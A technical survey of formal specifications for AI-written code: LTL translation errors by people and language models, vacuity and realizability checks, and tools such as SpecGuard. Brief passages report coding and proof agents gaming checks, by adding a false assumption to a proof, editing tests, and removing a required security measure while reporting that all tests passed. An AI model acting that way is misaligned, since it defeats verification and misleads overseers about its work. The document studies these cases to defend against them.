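Current work on AI-generated code mostly uses contracts for single functions. *A benchmark for vericoding* contains 12,504 tasks in Dafny, Verus and Lean in which a model writes code and a proof that the code meets a formal specification. Some come from APPS and HumanEval, two collections of Python exercises described in English, for which a language model wrote the Dafny specifications. The benchmarks listed in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) use the same three languages. In DafnyBench, a model fills in missing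 annotations such as loop invariants. In VERINA, it writes code, specification and proof in Lean, and in Dalek Bench, it writes proofs within an existing Lean project.

TLA+ is the usual choice for concurrent and distributed systems, and AI models now write it too. Contracts can cover part of such a system. If one function computes each step of the arbiter, its contract can require every step to preserve the invariant that rules out double grants, but the response rule still needs a temporal formula.

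## Turning English requirements into temporal formulas

The sentence "If x1 is ever true at some point, x2 must always be true" contains only everyday words. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) gave it to students who had just learned LTL and asked for a formula. Suppose x1 means "the printer has a fault" and x2 means "the warning light is on". At least three formulas fit the sentence:

| Formula | When the light must be on |
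|---|---|
| F x1 → G x2 | From the start of any run in which a fault ever occurs |
| G(x1 → G x2) | From the moment of the first fault onwards |
| G(x1 → X G x2) | From the step after the first fault onwards |

They disagree about a run in which the light comes on at the moment of the fault:

| Position | True propositions |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 1 | x1, x2 |
| 2 onwards | x2 |

This trace satisfies G(x1 → G x2) and G(x1 → X G x2), because the light is on from the fault onwards. It violates F x1 → G x2, because a fault occurs and the light is off at position 0. If the light came on only at position 2, the trace would satisfy G(x1 → X G x2) and neither of the others.

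F x1 → G x2 follows the English wording most closely, but it is an odd requirement for a warning light. The program can't predict a fault, so it would have to keep the light on from the start of every run in case one happened. If x1 meant "someone opens the vault" and x2 meant "the camera is recording", the same formula might be exactly what the owner wanted, so the grammar of the sentence isn't enough to determine the right formula.

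Other short requirements are just as ambiguous. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) discusses "every request is followed by a grant", which could mean a grant in the same step, in the next step or at any later step. The arbiter's formula G(r1 → F g1) accepts all three. Another example from the paper, "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually", is ambiguous even apart from timing, because "a and b do not hold" can mean that both are false or that at least one is. If a is always true and b and c are always false, the first reading, G((¬a ∧ ¬b) → F c), is true and the second, G(¬(a ∧ b) → F c), is false.

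Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSTAR*, found ambiguous requirements in the data researchers use to test translation systems. For example, a robot might be told to go to room A first, then go to room B and stay there. Two common test sets count a run as correct even if the robot passes through B on its way to A. Saha and colleagues think that run should fail, because whoever wrote the requirement presumably had a reason for including "first". They removed 60 sentences, 31% of the two sets, because the strict and loose readings led to different formulas.

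### Three tasks in one translation

Timing is only part of the work. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, separate three tasks, which for "every print job is eventually served" look like this:

- Lifting picks out the phrases that stand for basic facts, here "a client submits a job" and "the job is served".
- Grounding ties each phrase to something in the real program. "Served" might mean that the client has the printer, which the arbiter records as g1, or that the pages have come out, which the arbiter doesn't record at all.
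- Translation puts the facts into the right temporal structure, such as G(… → F …).

Mistakes in lifting are easy to overlook because the resulting formula looks tidy. In *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to find the propositions in "Mary will not join the team and will not play the flute". Several models turned the whole sentence into one proposition, so a tool that uses the formula cannot reason about the two facts separately. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) report that models also create separate propositions for opposites, such as "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful". A model checker treats these as unrelated variables, so both can be true at once unless someone adds a rule to prevent it.

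### Mistakes people make with LTL

Greenman and colleagues started their study after two of them heard a roboticist introduce LTL at a research talk and make a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Over two years they ran four rounds of questions. The first collected questions and typical wrong answers. The later rounds measured how often people went wrong:

| Round | Participants | Wrong when writing LTL from English | Wrong when explaining LTL in English |
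|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2020) | 90 students | used to develop the questions | used to develop the questions |
| 2 (2021) | 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 3 (2021) | 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 4 (2022) | 11 students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

All the researchers had seen LTL before, and 22 of the 29 worked at least partly in formal methods. Each wrote only two formulas, so the 28% error rate represents about 16 wrong answers.

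The most common mistake in writing was a missing "always". One question described a red light that, each time it is on, goes off at the next step and comes back on one step later. A correct answer is

G(red → (X ¬red ∧ X X red))

Without the G, the rule covers only the start of the run, as the arbiter's response rule did. People also omit an inner "always" and write G(x → y) when they need G(x → G y). In the printer example, the first formula would let the warning light go out as soon as the fault clears. English probably encourages the mistake, because a rule in English applies all the time unless someone limits it.

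Students had the most trouble reading "until" (U). Half the students in the second round and nine of the eleven in the fourth read U as the weak operator W at least once, and so missed that red U green requires the green light to come on. A smaller group believed that red has to go off when green comes on, which U does not require. Both misreadings match everyday usage, where "Wait here until I call" doesn't promise a call but suggests that the waiting ends when the call comes. One survey formula, (red U blue) ∧ G red, reveals both errors. It means that red is always on and blue comes on at some point. Someone who reads U as W will leave out the blue light, and someone who expects red to go off will think the formula contradicts itself.

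Even specialists made a third mistake, with "eventually". One question required the red light to be on at exactly one position, whether the first or a later one. Four researchers and fifteen students in the later rounds gave answers based on the same misunderstanding, such as

F(red ∧ X G ¬red)

The formula F (red ∧ X G ¬red) holds if red is on at some point and never again, so it also accepts a trace where red is on at positions 0, 3 and 8. The people who wrote it apparently took F to mean the first time red is on. A correct formula is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red), which also requires red to be off before that point. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. They also wrongly call (G red) U ¬red, a common incorrect answer, unsatisfiable. Any trace that starts with red off satisfies it, because U requires nothing of its left-hand side when its right-hand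 side is already true.

Some of the answers marked wrong were reasonable. "Blue will turn on" was supposed to mean F blue, but some students wrote ¬blue ∧ F blue, since a light that is already on can't turn on. Such answers made up only 18 of the roughly 134 wrong ones in the second round, so ambiguous wording explains only a small part of the 47%. The students also had no checker to test their formulas, although a checker doesn't catch a mistake made in both the formula and the program, as in the reactor example.

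The study changed one tool. In the specification language Electrum, X is written as "after", and a space between two conditions means "and". Some students wrote "Red after (not Red)", as they would in English, and Electrum accepted this without warning as "Red is on, and Red is off in the next state". The maintainers of Alloy, the modelling tool that Electrum extends, agreed that only a line break should count as an implicit "and", so the students' version will produce an error message.

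### How often language models get the formula right

Danso and colleagues tested seven language models on 306 sentences derived from Greenman's study and 141 from textbooks. The models received the propositions with each sentence, so they mainly had to get the timing right. The researchers graded each answer by using the model checker NuSMV to test whether the model's formula and the reference formula imply each other. If they do, they accept exactly the same traces, even if they are written differently.

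Averaged over all models and prompts, 24.37% of the formulas were equivalent to the reference, and about half the outputs were not valid LTL. Results improved a great deal when the models wrote each formula as a Python object, such as Always(Implies(r1, Eventually(g1))), which a program then converted to LTL. The strongest models then got over 61% right, and the best single result was 72%. Python is more familiar to the models than LTL. The main error was misplaced scope, and the nested form makes it harder to leave unclear which part of the sentence an operator covers.

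The model's formula was strictly weaker (too loose) than the reference in about 10% of cases and strictly stronger (too strict) in about 7%. The model therefore under-specified slightly more often than it over-specified, although Danso and colleagues see a tendency to over-specify in these figures. Formulas that are too weak are also more dangerous, because they let faulty programs pass.

The models in this test, which include GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations old. In a rerun on 56 of the sentences from Greenman's study, Claude 4.5 scored between 46% and 54%, depending on the prompt. That is close to the students' success rate, although the questions were not the same.

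Newcomb and Ochoa tested six newer models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 requirements from real software documents. Each model translated every requirement five times, choosing its own propositions. On a single attempt, GPT 5.2 was right 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%, and the average for all six was 74%. Four of the models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, produced at least one correct formula in five attempts for 14 of the 15 requirements, but somebody still has to identify the correct one.

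Differences between the tests probably explain most of the gap between 24% and 74%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested in both and scored just over 61% with the Python format in one and 73% in the other. Newcomb and Ochoa also graded by hand, perhaps leniently. They marked every formula for the first requirement correct, including GPT 5.2's (f ∨ ¬a) → X e, which has no outer G and so covers only the start of a run. Unless that requirement is about start-up, they accepted the omission the students made most often.

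The hardest requirement in their set allows a manual override except during two special conditions. Only about one attempt in six was right. A typical wrong answer was

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

where a means that automatic mode is active, e and h are the special conditions and p means that the override is permitted. If e is true, the left side is false, so the whole implication is true whether or not the override is permitted. The formula never forbids anything during the special conditions, which was the reason for having the requirement. A prohibition needs the condition on the left, as in G((e ∨ h) → ¬p).

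Automatic checks miss most translation mistakes. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, trained a translation system on requirements from thirteen fields and had it reject any formula satisfied by no trace or by every trace. On their test set, 27.8% of the system's formulas were equivalent to the reference, compared with 15.4% for the best general-purpose model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the wrong formulas, 71.6% passed all the checks. These formulas were well-formed and constrained the program, but did not express the requirement's meaning.

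Real requirements can also be much longer than test sentences. Saha and colleagues compared a standard test set, whose sentences average 9 words, with sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273 words. Four translators based on language models produced equivalent formulas for 86.7% of the short sentences and 25.0% of the legal sections. When the four formulas are not all equivalent, at least one is wrong or the text is ambiguous, but agreement doesn't prove that the formulas are right.

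### Matching words to program variables

English and colleagues built VLTL-Bench to measure each task separately. It contains thousands of sentences about a warehouse, a search-and-rescue robot and a set of traffic lights. One warehouse sentence mentions the "long chair" and the "glass for alcoholic beverage", which are named bench and wine_glass in the program.

With the phrases already replaced by placeholders such as prop_1, a small model trained for the task translated every sentence correctly. This sounds better than it is, because the sentences come from only 43 templates. Finding the phrases was also fairly easy for the best model tested, GPT-4.1-mini. Grounding was much harder:

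| Setting | Single phrases matched correctly | Sentences with every phrase matched |
|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 82.3% | 68.6% |
| Traffic lights | 69.5% | 51.4% |
| Warehouse | 34.4% | 13.0% |

These are the best results from three small, old GPT models. Some come from prompts that gave examples but didn't list the program's names, so the model had to guess, for instance, that a long chair is called a bench. The warehouse figures are the lowest, even though their prompt included the full description.

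The best complete system scored between 46% and 60%, depending on the setting. In the warehouse setting it scored 46.2%, even though only 13.0% of sentences had every phrase matched. Some formulas probably passed by luck. The complete systems' scores are almost identical to those from a simpler test, in which a formula only has to accept one good trace and reject one bad one, and a formula about the wrong object can do that by chance.

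A mistake in grounding is hard to notice by reading the formula. G(r1 → F g1) is a good response rule, but if g1 records that the arbiter has queued the job rather than that the client has the printer, proving the formula doesn't show that the client ever gets the printer. Describing each proposition helps; Quansah and Bonnah's system scored 27.8% with the descriptions and 19.3% without them.

### Patterns, restricted English and grammars

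Most requirements have one of a few common shapes, so engineers don't have to build each formula from nothing. Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published a catalogue of specification patterns in 1998, based on industrial and academic examples. The engineer chooses a pattern and a scope, which is the part of the run where the pattern applies, and copies the formula:

| Pattern | Scope | Formula |
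|---|---|---|
| p never happens | the whole run | G ¬p |
| every p leads to s | the whole run | G(p → F s) |
| no p before the first s | the whole run | ¬p W s |
| p always holds | after q | G(q → G p) |

The last row is one reading of the warning-light sentence. To select it, the engineer has to choose "after q" over "the whole run", the decision the English sentence left open. The catalogue also protects against forgetting a G. It doesn't cover requirements that have none of the listed shapes, and an engineer can still choose the wrong row.

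Restricted English works in a similar way but keeps the requirement readable. The tool FRET uses fixed rules to translate sentences in a structured language called FRETish into temporal logic. People writing requirements have to learn the language first, which Newcomb and Ochoa consider a real drawback. Quansah and Bonnah use a language model to rewrite free English as sentences such as "always, if p, then eventually, q", which an ordinary program then converts to LTL. Without this middle step, equivalence fell from 27.8% to 16.7%. Such a language still needs brackets, because the rules that Quansah and Bonnah print turn both (p U q) ∧ r and p U (q ∧ r) into "p until q and r".

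A grammar can also control what a language model writes. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it gives every token v in its vocabulary a score z_v. English, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs*, use the rules of temporal logic to find the set V of tokens that may come next, and set all other scores to minus infinity. The probability of an allowed token is then

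p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u), with the sum over all u in V

At each step, the model can choose from only 1 to 20 of some 32,000 tokens, and the result is always a well-formed formula. After "G(r1 →", for instance, it can't close the bracket, because the implication needs a right-hand side. But the grammar allows it to continue with either g1, an immediate grant, or F g1, an eventual one.

Andresel and colleagues used 70 requirements to test how often models small enough to run on a company's own computers wrote valid and correct formulas. When they put the grammar in the prompt and enforced it as the model wrote, Mistral-Nemo-12B's share of valid formulas rose from 51.4% to 85.7%, but its share of correct ones fell from 31.4% to 27.1%. When they added a few similar solved examples to each prompt, many of them based on Dwyer's patterns, 67.1% of the formulas were correct.

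The examples also reflect how the people who wrote them interpreted the English. For the sentence about a and b, the system used the same reading as the stored example, and its answer changed when Andresel and colleagues changed the example. A company could use this to enforce its own conventions, but one badly chosen example can put the same mistake into many specifications.

### Letting users judge traces

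A person who asks for a program may not be able to read a formula, but can usually tell whether a particular run is acceptable. For the warning light, one question would rule out at least one of the three formulas: "The light was off, then came on at the moment of the fault and stayed on. Is that all right?" The user can answer without knowing what U or G means.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a method for learning a formula in LTL over finite traces from a user's answers to questions. The algorithm lists all formulas up to a certain size that agree with the answers so far. It takes its current best guess and another candidate, finds a trace on which they differ and asks the user about it. Each answer eliminates at least one of the two, and often many others. If no such trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent,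 and the algorithm drops the other candidate without asking.

In their example, a robot picks up objects and delivers them. At one point the best guess is that a delivery must follow every pickup at some later step:

G(pickup → F X deliver)

The rival also forbids a second pickup before the delivery:

G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver))

The program shows the user the trace "pickup, pickup, deliver". The user rejects it, so the rival formula becomes the new best guess. The program confirms that this formula is correct after 16 labelled traces. It needed 20 without the plain-English hint that something had to be delivered after a pickup.

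Across 36 test formulas, the method always found the right one when it compared all the candidates. On average it needed fewer than seven questions beyond ten initial traces, even with up to 5.1 million candidates. The "user" in these tests was a program that knew the correct formula and never made a mistake. A real person might hesitate over an unusual run or answer inconsistently, and one wrong answer eliminates the correct formula. The method also starts from given propositions, so it can't discover that the user cares about something they don't cover, such as which object the robot delivered.

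Saha and colleagues also look for traces on which candidate formulas disagree, but their system generates the candidates with language models, checks the traces against the English text, and sends corrections back to the models. On the driving law, the final formulas met a necessary condition for correctness in 89 of 106 sections. If every model reverses the same implication, as often happened with the override requirement, the candidates may not disagree on any trace, so the method may miss the error. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (*Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation*, 2026) keeps several scored readings of a sentence instead of choosing one, but leaves it to future work to let the user choose among them.

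For developers who don't know temporal logic, Newcomb and Ochoa recommend ltl2timeline, a tool that draws a formula as events along a line. A drawing of (f ∨ ¬a) → X e should show a condition at the start of the run and nothing after it, which is easier to notice than a missing G. They also had each model explain its formula in English, but this is a less reliable check, because a model that has misplaced an operator may still describe the intended requirement rather than the formula it wrote.

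## Specifications that hold trivially or cannot be met

Some mistakes in a specification are detectable without knowing what its author wanted. If every possible program satisfies a formula, or no program can, the formula is wrong whatever the intent was. Four defects of this kind are easy to confuse:

| Defect | Meaning | Arbiter example |
|---|---|---|
| Tautology | Every trace satisfies the formula, so every program does | G(r1 → F(g1 ∨ r1)) |
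| Vacuous pass | A program satisfies the formula only because the situation it covers never arises | G(r1 → F g1), if client 1 never makes a request |
| Contradiction | No trace satisfies the formula, so no program does | G ¬(g1 ∧ g2) ∧ G F g1 ∧ F G g2 |
| Unrealizable specification | Some traces satisfy the formula, but no program can guarantee it whatever the clients do | G(g1 ↔ X r1) |

The intended rule behind the tautology may have been that every request leads to a grant or, later, to a repeated request. But F includes the present, so the original request already makes F(g1 ∨ r1) true. Replacing F with X F would express that rule.

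The contradiction could arise if someone wanted both clients served again and again but wrote F G g2 instead of G F g2. F G g2 gives client 2 the resource permanently from some point on. Checking the formula's three parts in pairs would not reveal the mistake, because any two of them are compatible.

A vacuous pass depends on both the program and the formula, but the other three defects depend only on the formula, so a tool can look for them before anyone writes code.

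### Checking a formula against every trace

*A Multi-Encoding Approach for LTL Symbolic Satisfiability Checking* (Rozier and Vardi, 2011) describes how to find tautologies and contradictions with an ordinary model checker. The engineer gives the checker a "universal model", which can produce every possible trace. For the arbiter, this model has 16 states, and each can be followed by any state, including itself.

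A formula is a tautology if the universal model, which contains every possible trace, satisfies it, and a contradiction if the universal model satisfies its negation. Otherwise, the model checker returns a counterexample to the negation. This is a trace that satisfies the formula, and the engineer can read it to see what the formula allows. Checking satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, like LTL model checking. Rozier and Vardi recommend repeating the check on the whole set of requirements whenever someone adds or changes one.

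A satisfiability check can miss requirements that no arbiter can meet. Suppose a typing error turns the response rule into G(r1 → F(g1 ∧ g2)), which requires a double grant after every request from client 1, while another formula forbids double grants. The two formulas are satisfiable together, because a trace without requests from client 1 satisfies both. Rozier and Vardi overlook this case when they call "always (b1 → eventually b2)" unsatisfiable if b2 can never be true. The formula then only forbids b1. In the arbiter example, the two formulas together forbid requests from client 1, which the arbiter cannot prevent.

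### Detecting a vacuous pass

Suppose a model checker reports that an arbiter satisfies G(r1 → F g1). The engineer may have left out of the model the step in which client 1 makes a request, and then the report says nothing about how the arbiter treats client 1. To find out whether a part of the formula matters, a tool can do the following:

1. Choose a part of the formula, such as g1.
2. Replace it with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy. For g1 this is "false".
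3. Check the new formula. If it passes too, the chosen part made no difference to the result.

Replacing g1 with "false" turns the formula into G(r1 → F false), which is equivalent to G ¬r1. If the arbiter's model satisfies this formula, client 1 never makes a request and the original pass was vacuous. If not, the counterexample is a run in which client 1 makes a request. The original formula also holds on that run, so the request is eventually granted.

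One replacement is enough, because any other replacement for g1 would make the formula easier to satisfy. This reasoning works when the chosen part occurs only once. Formulas that repeat a proposition can need methods that take more computation.

The tool can also replace r1 with "true", which makes the formula harder to satisfy because r1 is to the left of the arrow. The formula becomes G F g1. An arbiter that gives the clients alternate turns without looking at their requests satisfies this, so the tool reports that r1 made no difference. The report is correct, but the arbiter may still be what its owner wanted.

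Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM, who developed an efficient method for detecting vacuous passes in the 1990s, reported that about 20% of formulas typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design. In their experience, these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the model of the environment. In *Vacuity in practice*, however, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues cite studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. They also warn that users of the slower detection methods may wait a long time for results that don't interest them.

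AI-written specifications can pass vacuously too. Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 turn the written requirements for four hardware designs into formal properties. One design was a queue with the usage rule that a producer must not add an item while the queue is full. One copy of the model treated this rule as an assumption about the producer, which excludes every run in which the producer breaks it. A vacuity check found that two of that copy's properties were vacuous.

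Across the whole hardware study, designs violated a requirement in 244 cases. Accepting a requirement whenever the prover confirmed the properties the model had written would have certified 56 of these cases, or 23%. Most of the faulty properties had the wrong timing, conditions or choices between conflicting rules, so vacuity checks alone would not have been enough. Shashank's system also compares independently written versions of each property, and it certified none of the 244. However, it accepted only 31 of 104 formalized requirements on the reference designs without human review.

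Many checks on the work of AI agents are test suites or short commands, and *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that no automatic vacuity detector exists for these. For example, a test command might succeed because it found no tests to run. The natural counterpart to replacing g1 with "false" would be to deliberately damage the agent's output and see whether the command still succeeds.

### Realizability as a game

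The formula G(g1 ↔ X r1) requires client 1 to have the resource at exactly the steps just before its requests. A trace in which r1 and g1 are always true satisfies it. But to set g1 correctly at each step, the arbiter would need the next value of r1 in advance. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, says of a similar example that it "requires clairvoyance". The reverse, G(r1 ↔ X g1), only requires the arbiter to store the value of r1 for one step.

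Logicians describe the difference as a game between the program and its environment, here the two clients. At each step the environment chooses the requests, and then the program chooses the grants. The program's choice can depend on every request so far but not on later ones. The game goes on forever, and the program wins if the resulting trace satisfies the formula.

Let xᵢ be the requests at position i and yᵢ the grants. For a formula φ:

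- φ is satisfiable if there are sequences x₀, x₁, … and y₀, y₁, … whose combined trace satisfies φ.
- φ is realizable if there is a strategy f such that, for every sequence x₀, x₁, …, choosing yᵢ = f(x₀, …, xᵢ) produces a trace that satisfies φ.

In the game for G(g1 ↔ X r1), client 1 wins at position 1 by making no request if the arbiter made a grant at position 0, and making a request if the arbiter made no grant.

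A winning strategy is a program that meets the specification, so solving the game can replace writing the program by hand. This is called reactive synthesis. According to Pnueli, researchers around 1981 still treated satisfiability as sufficient, which gives acceptable programs only if the environment cooperates fully. Roni Rosner argued in 1988 that a program must meet its specification even in a hostile environment, and showed the next year that the worst-case complexity of synthesis is doubly exponential. Pnueli thinks this result discouraged research on synthesis for a long time.

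Simple formulas are much cheaper. For a safety rule such as G ¬(g1 ∧ g2), an algorithm can work backwards from the bad states:

1. Mark every state that has no double grant.
2. Remove the mark from any state where the environment has a move after which the program cannot reach a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more marks disappear.

The program wins if it can start in a marked state for every opening move by the environment. The arbiter wins this game easily because it can always avoid making a new grant.

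Pnueli's slides also contain an unrealizable arbiter specification. Under its protocol, the arbiter cannot take back a grant until the client withdraws its request. The arbiter must avoid double grants and answer every client, but as in the fairness example, it cannot do both if client 1 never gives the resource back. The three arbiter formulas from the earlier sections, two response rules and the rule against double grants, are realizable only because they let the arbiter interrupt a client. Switching the printer between the clients at every step satisfies all three, but neither client would get a usable page.

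Ordinary requests for code can also be unrealizable. Shashank gave three Claude models seven rules for calculating the price of an online order, including free shipping from $50 and a ban on lowering the charge when a customer adds items. A $49.99 cart costs $54.98 with shipping, but adding a one-cent item lowers the charge to $50.00. Both rules can hold in a run where every cart stays below $50, so they aren't a contradiction in the table's sense. But the store doesn't control what customers buy, and no program can follow both rules for every cart.

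All three models detected the conflict but resolved it differently. Each wrote between 134 and 745 tests for its own code, which passed them all but still broke one of the rules. Shashank's system found the problem before any code existed, by taking pairs of inputs near the numbers in the rules and using a solver to check whether any outputs would satisfy the rules. It found nine of the ten conflicts Shashank planted across ten such tasks.

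### Meeting a specification by breaking its assumption

The usual repair for an unrealizable specification is to add an assumption about the environment, such as that every client eventually releases the printer. The specification then has the form "assumption → guarantee". An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so a program can also satisfy the specification by making the assumption fail.

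Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a football coach who promises to win a match provided that none of the team's players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player shortly before the end. Their formal example, with the names used for the arbiter, is:

(G F r1 ∧ G(r1 → X(¬r1 W g1))) → G(r1 → X g1)

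In this arbiter specification, the assumption is that client 1 makes infinitely many requests (G F r1) but never repeats one before getting a grant. The guarantee is a grant one step after each request. An arbiter that never grants anything satisfies this specification. After its first request, client 1 either makes no more requests, which makes G F r1 false, or makes another, which violates the other half of the assumption. The assumption fails in both cases, so the whole formula is true and a synthesis tool may return this arbiter as a correct solution.

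GR(1), a popular restricted form of synthesis, closes part of the loophole by requiring the program to keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment has kept its safety assumptions. The useless arbiter then fails the specification, because it misses the deadline for the first grant before client 1 has violated any assumption. But if the guarantee is G(r1 → F g1), which sets no deadline, the useless arbiter can still satisfy the specification.

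An engineer can test for the problem by swapping the roles in the game and checking whether the client can satisfy the assumption whatever the arbiter does. Here the client can't, because it depends on the arbiter for grants. An assumption that the client will release the printer passes, because the client can always do so. Bloem and colleagues consider this test rather strict, since it also rejects assumptions that a reasonable program would never undermine.

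An assumption may excuse a program from too much even if the program can't influence whether it holds. If the specification assumes that clients never make requests at the same moment, two simultaneous requests release the arbiter from all its obligations for the rest of the run. Bloem and colleagues would prefer a program that keeps serving clients as well as it can, but the implication from assumptions to guarantees doesn't require this.

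*TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to prove properties of real systems described in TLA+. One agent exploited the same loophole by adding an assumption equivalent to "false" to its proof about the coordination service ZooKeeper, from which the required theorem followed immediately. The benchmark now makes the original specification read-only and rejects new assumptions. Similarly, a contract holds trivially if no input can meet its precondition.

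### AI-written assertions that restate a definition

In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (2026), Hillel Wayne examined a project whose Alloy and TLA+ specifications were apparently written by AI for a developer with little experience of formal methods. Wayne teaches formal methods and had earlier called AI a "specification force multiplier" for experts. By March 2026, 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub contained the word "Claude", so Wayne could see what beginners were producing.

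The Alloy specification is about importing snapshots of data, which may or may not be signed. Let u mean "the policy allows unsigned imports" and s mean "the snapshot is signed". The specification defines canImport as u ∨ s and then asks Alloy to check two assertions:

| Assertion | As written | With the definition filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Deny unsigned imports | (¬u ∧ ¬s) → ¬canImport | (¬u ∧ ¬s) → ¬(u ∨ s) |
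| Accept signed imports | s → canImport | s → (u ∨ s) |

Both formulas in the last column are tautologies, so the assertions would at most catch a mistake in the definition, such as "and" instead of "or". The file lacks a line it needs to compile, so nobody had run the check.

The specification also gives each snapshot a set of signatures, but nothing connects this set to s. An assertion that every snapshot imported under a strict policy has at least one signature would have failed, with a counterexample in which s is true and the set is empty. That assertion is hardly longer than the other two and would have exposed a gap in the design.

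Wayne found the same pattern in the project's TLA+ code. One action records that the program has detected an attack and, in the same step, sets the decision to "block". The property to check is that the decision is "block" whenever the program has detected an attack. Wayne calls such properties "obvious", since they fail only if someone forgets a condition or an update. The value of formal methods lies in checking "subtle" properties, which fail because of concurrency or an error several steps earlier. Wayne reports seeing the problem in almost every AI-written specification.

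One counterexample comes from Cheng Huang, an experienced specifier, whose project includes an AI-written property requiring that no read return a version of the data older than one already committed. Huang's system already had a complete specification in another language, though, so it isn't clear whether the AI, the existing specification or Huang's skill deserves the credit. Wayne and a client also tried to get Claude to write a good liveness property, but failed even with explicit instructions. Wayne was unsure whether the cause was a lack of training data or the difficulty of liveness itself, and warned that the whole article might be "laughably obsolete by June".

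Two later studies show a large improvement in proving liveness properties, but the properties already existed, and thinking of them is a different task. In *TLA-Verus*, Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) collected 16,459 pairs of TLA+ specifications and properties, translated them into Verus and had Claude Opus look for proofs. Opus proved 492 of a sample of 500 agent-written translations, but the sample included only properties it had already proved in another translation. In Cheng and colleagues' harder benchmark, whose properties also include liveness properties, GPT-6.1 Sol proved 31 of 70.

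Strelbytska and colleagues' translations also contain trivial or vacuous properties, meaning that Verus accepted them without a proof. These make up 1,235 (9%) of the 13,608 properties that the translating agents judged provable. Some may already have been trivial in the original TLA+, before the agents translated them.

Evidence on how well AI writes specifications for single functions is mixed. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) had code models add assertions to correct programs. Many of the assertions failed on the correct program or were too weak to reject a faulty one. On 187 competition-style tasks from VERINA, however, the AI system SpecGuard wrote 180 specifications that Lean proved equivalent to the human-written ones. Those tasks describe the required result precisely, so they don't test whether a model can do what Wayne wanted and think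 of an important property that nobody has mentioned.

### SpecGuard: proving that a task contradicts its tests

*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) is designed to find contradictions in the tasks that people give to coding agents. Such a task usually consists of a description, existing code and tests. If a test requires something that the description rules out, no honest solution can pass. Agents then often edit the test or write code whose only purpose is to pass it. In one case, an agent removed a security measure that the task required it to preserve, then reported that all tests passed.

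SpecGuard looks for the conflict before the coding agent starts. It uses a language model in three separate roles:

1. The first reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean function that computes the intended result.
2. The second translates the tests into Lean without judging them.
3. The third writes a "connector", which feeds each test's input to the Lean function and compares the result with what the test demands.

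Lean then checks a proof that the function fails at least one test. For example, one task required years to have four digits, so year 1 should be written as "0001", but an altered test expected "001". The Lean function pads every year to four digits, so Lean only has to calculate its output for year 1 and compare it with "001". Any program that agrees with the Lean function must fail the same test.

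Biyani and Dvijotham tried this on 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues in Python projects, after altering one test in each to contradict the description. They also ran the unaltered tasks to measure false alarms. All figures are percentages of tasks:

| System | Conflict detected | Of which proved in Lean | Conflict missed | Inconclusive | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
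| SpecGuard, GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 51.1 | 8.1 | 34.9 | 6.0 |
| SpecGuard, Claude Opus 5 | 70.5 | 47.0 | 4.3 | 25.2 | 3.4 |
| SpecGuard, Claude Fable 5 | 72.8 | 49.6 | 6.6 | 20.6 | 4.0 |
| SpecGuard, Kimi K3 | 58.5 | 47.9 | 8.6 | 33.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge | 60.2 | none | 39.8 | 0.0 | 2.3 |

The "proved" column is also a percentage of all tasks, not of the detected conflicts. The best detection rate, 72.8%, and the best proof rate, 51.1%, come from different models.

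The judge in the last row read the code and tests and gave a verdict by majority vote over five attempts. It wrongly cleared 39.8% of the conflicted tasks, compared with 8.1% for SpecGuard using the same model, but it detected slightly more conflicts and raised fewer false alarms. SpecGuard wrongly cleared fewer tasks because it returned no verdict on about a third of them. Holding back these inconclusive tasks along with the flagged ones would stop about 92% of the conflicted tasks, but also roughly 24% of the sound ones.

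A Lean proof shows only that the translated description and the translated tests conflict. An experienced Lean user checked whether the translations were faithful in 60 of the certified conflicts, 15 from each model, and judged 52 faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. The 52 included all 30 from the two Claude models, 12 of 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol and 10 of 15 from Kimi K3.

One of the certificates was itself vacuous. The altered test required an error where, according to the description, the program should save a file normally. The Lean code had no way to represent an error, so the connector returned "false" whatever the test required. The verdict was right, but Lean would have accepted the same proof for any requirement, including the original, correct one. Replacing the requirement and checking again, as in vacuity detection, would have revealed this.

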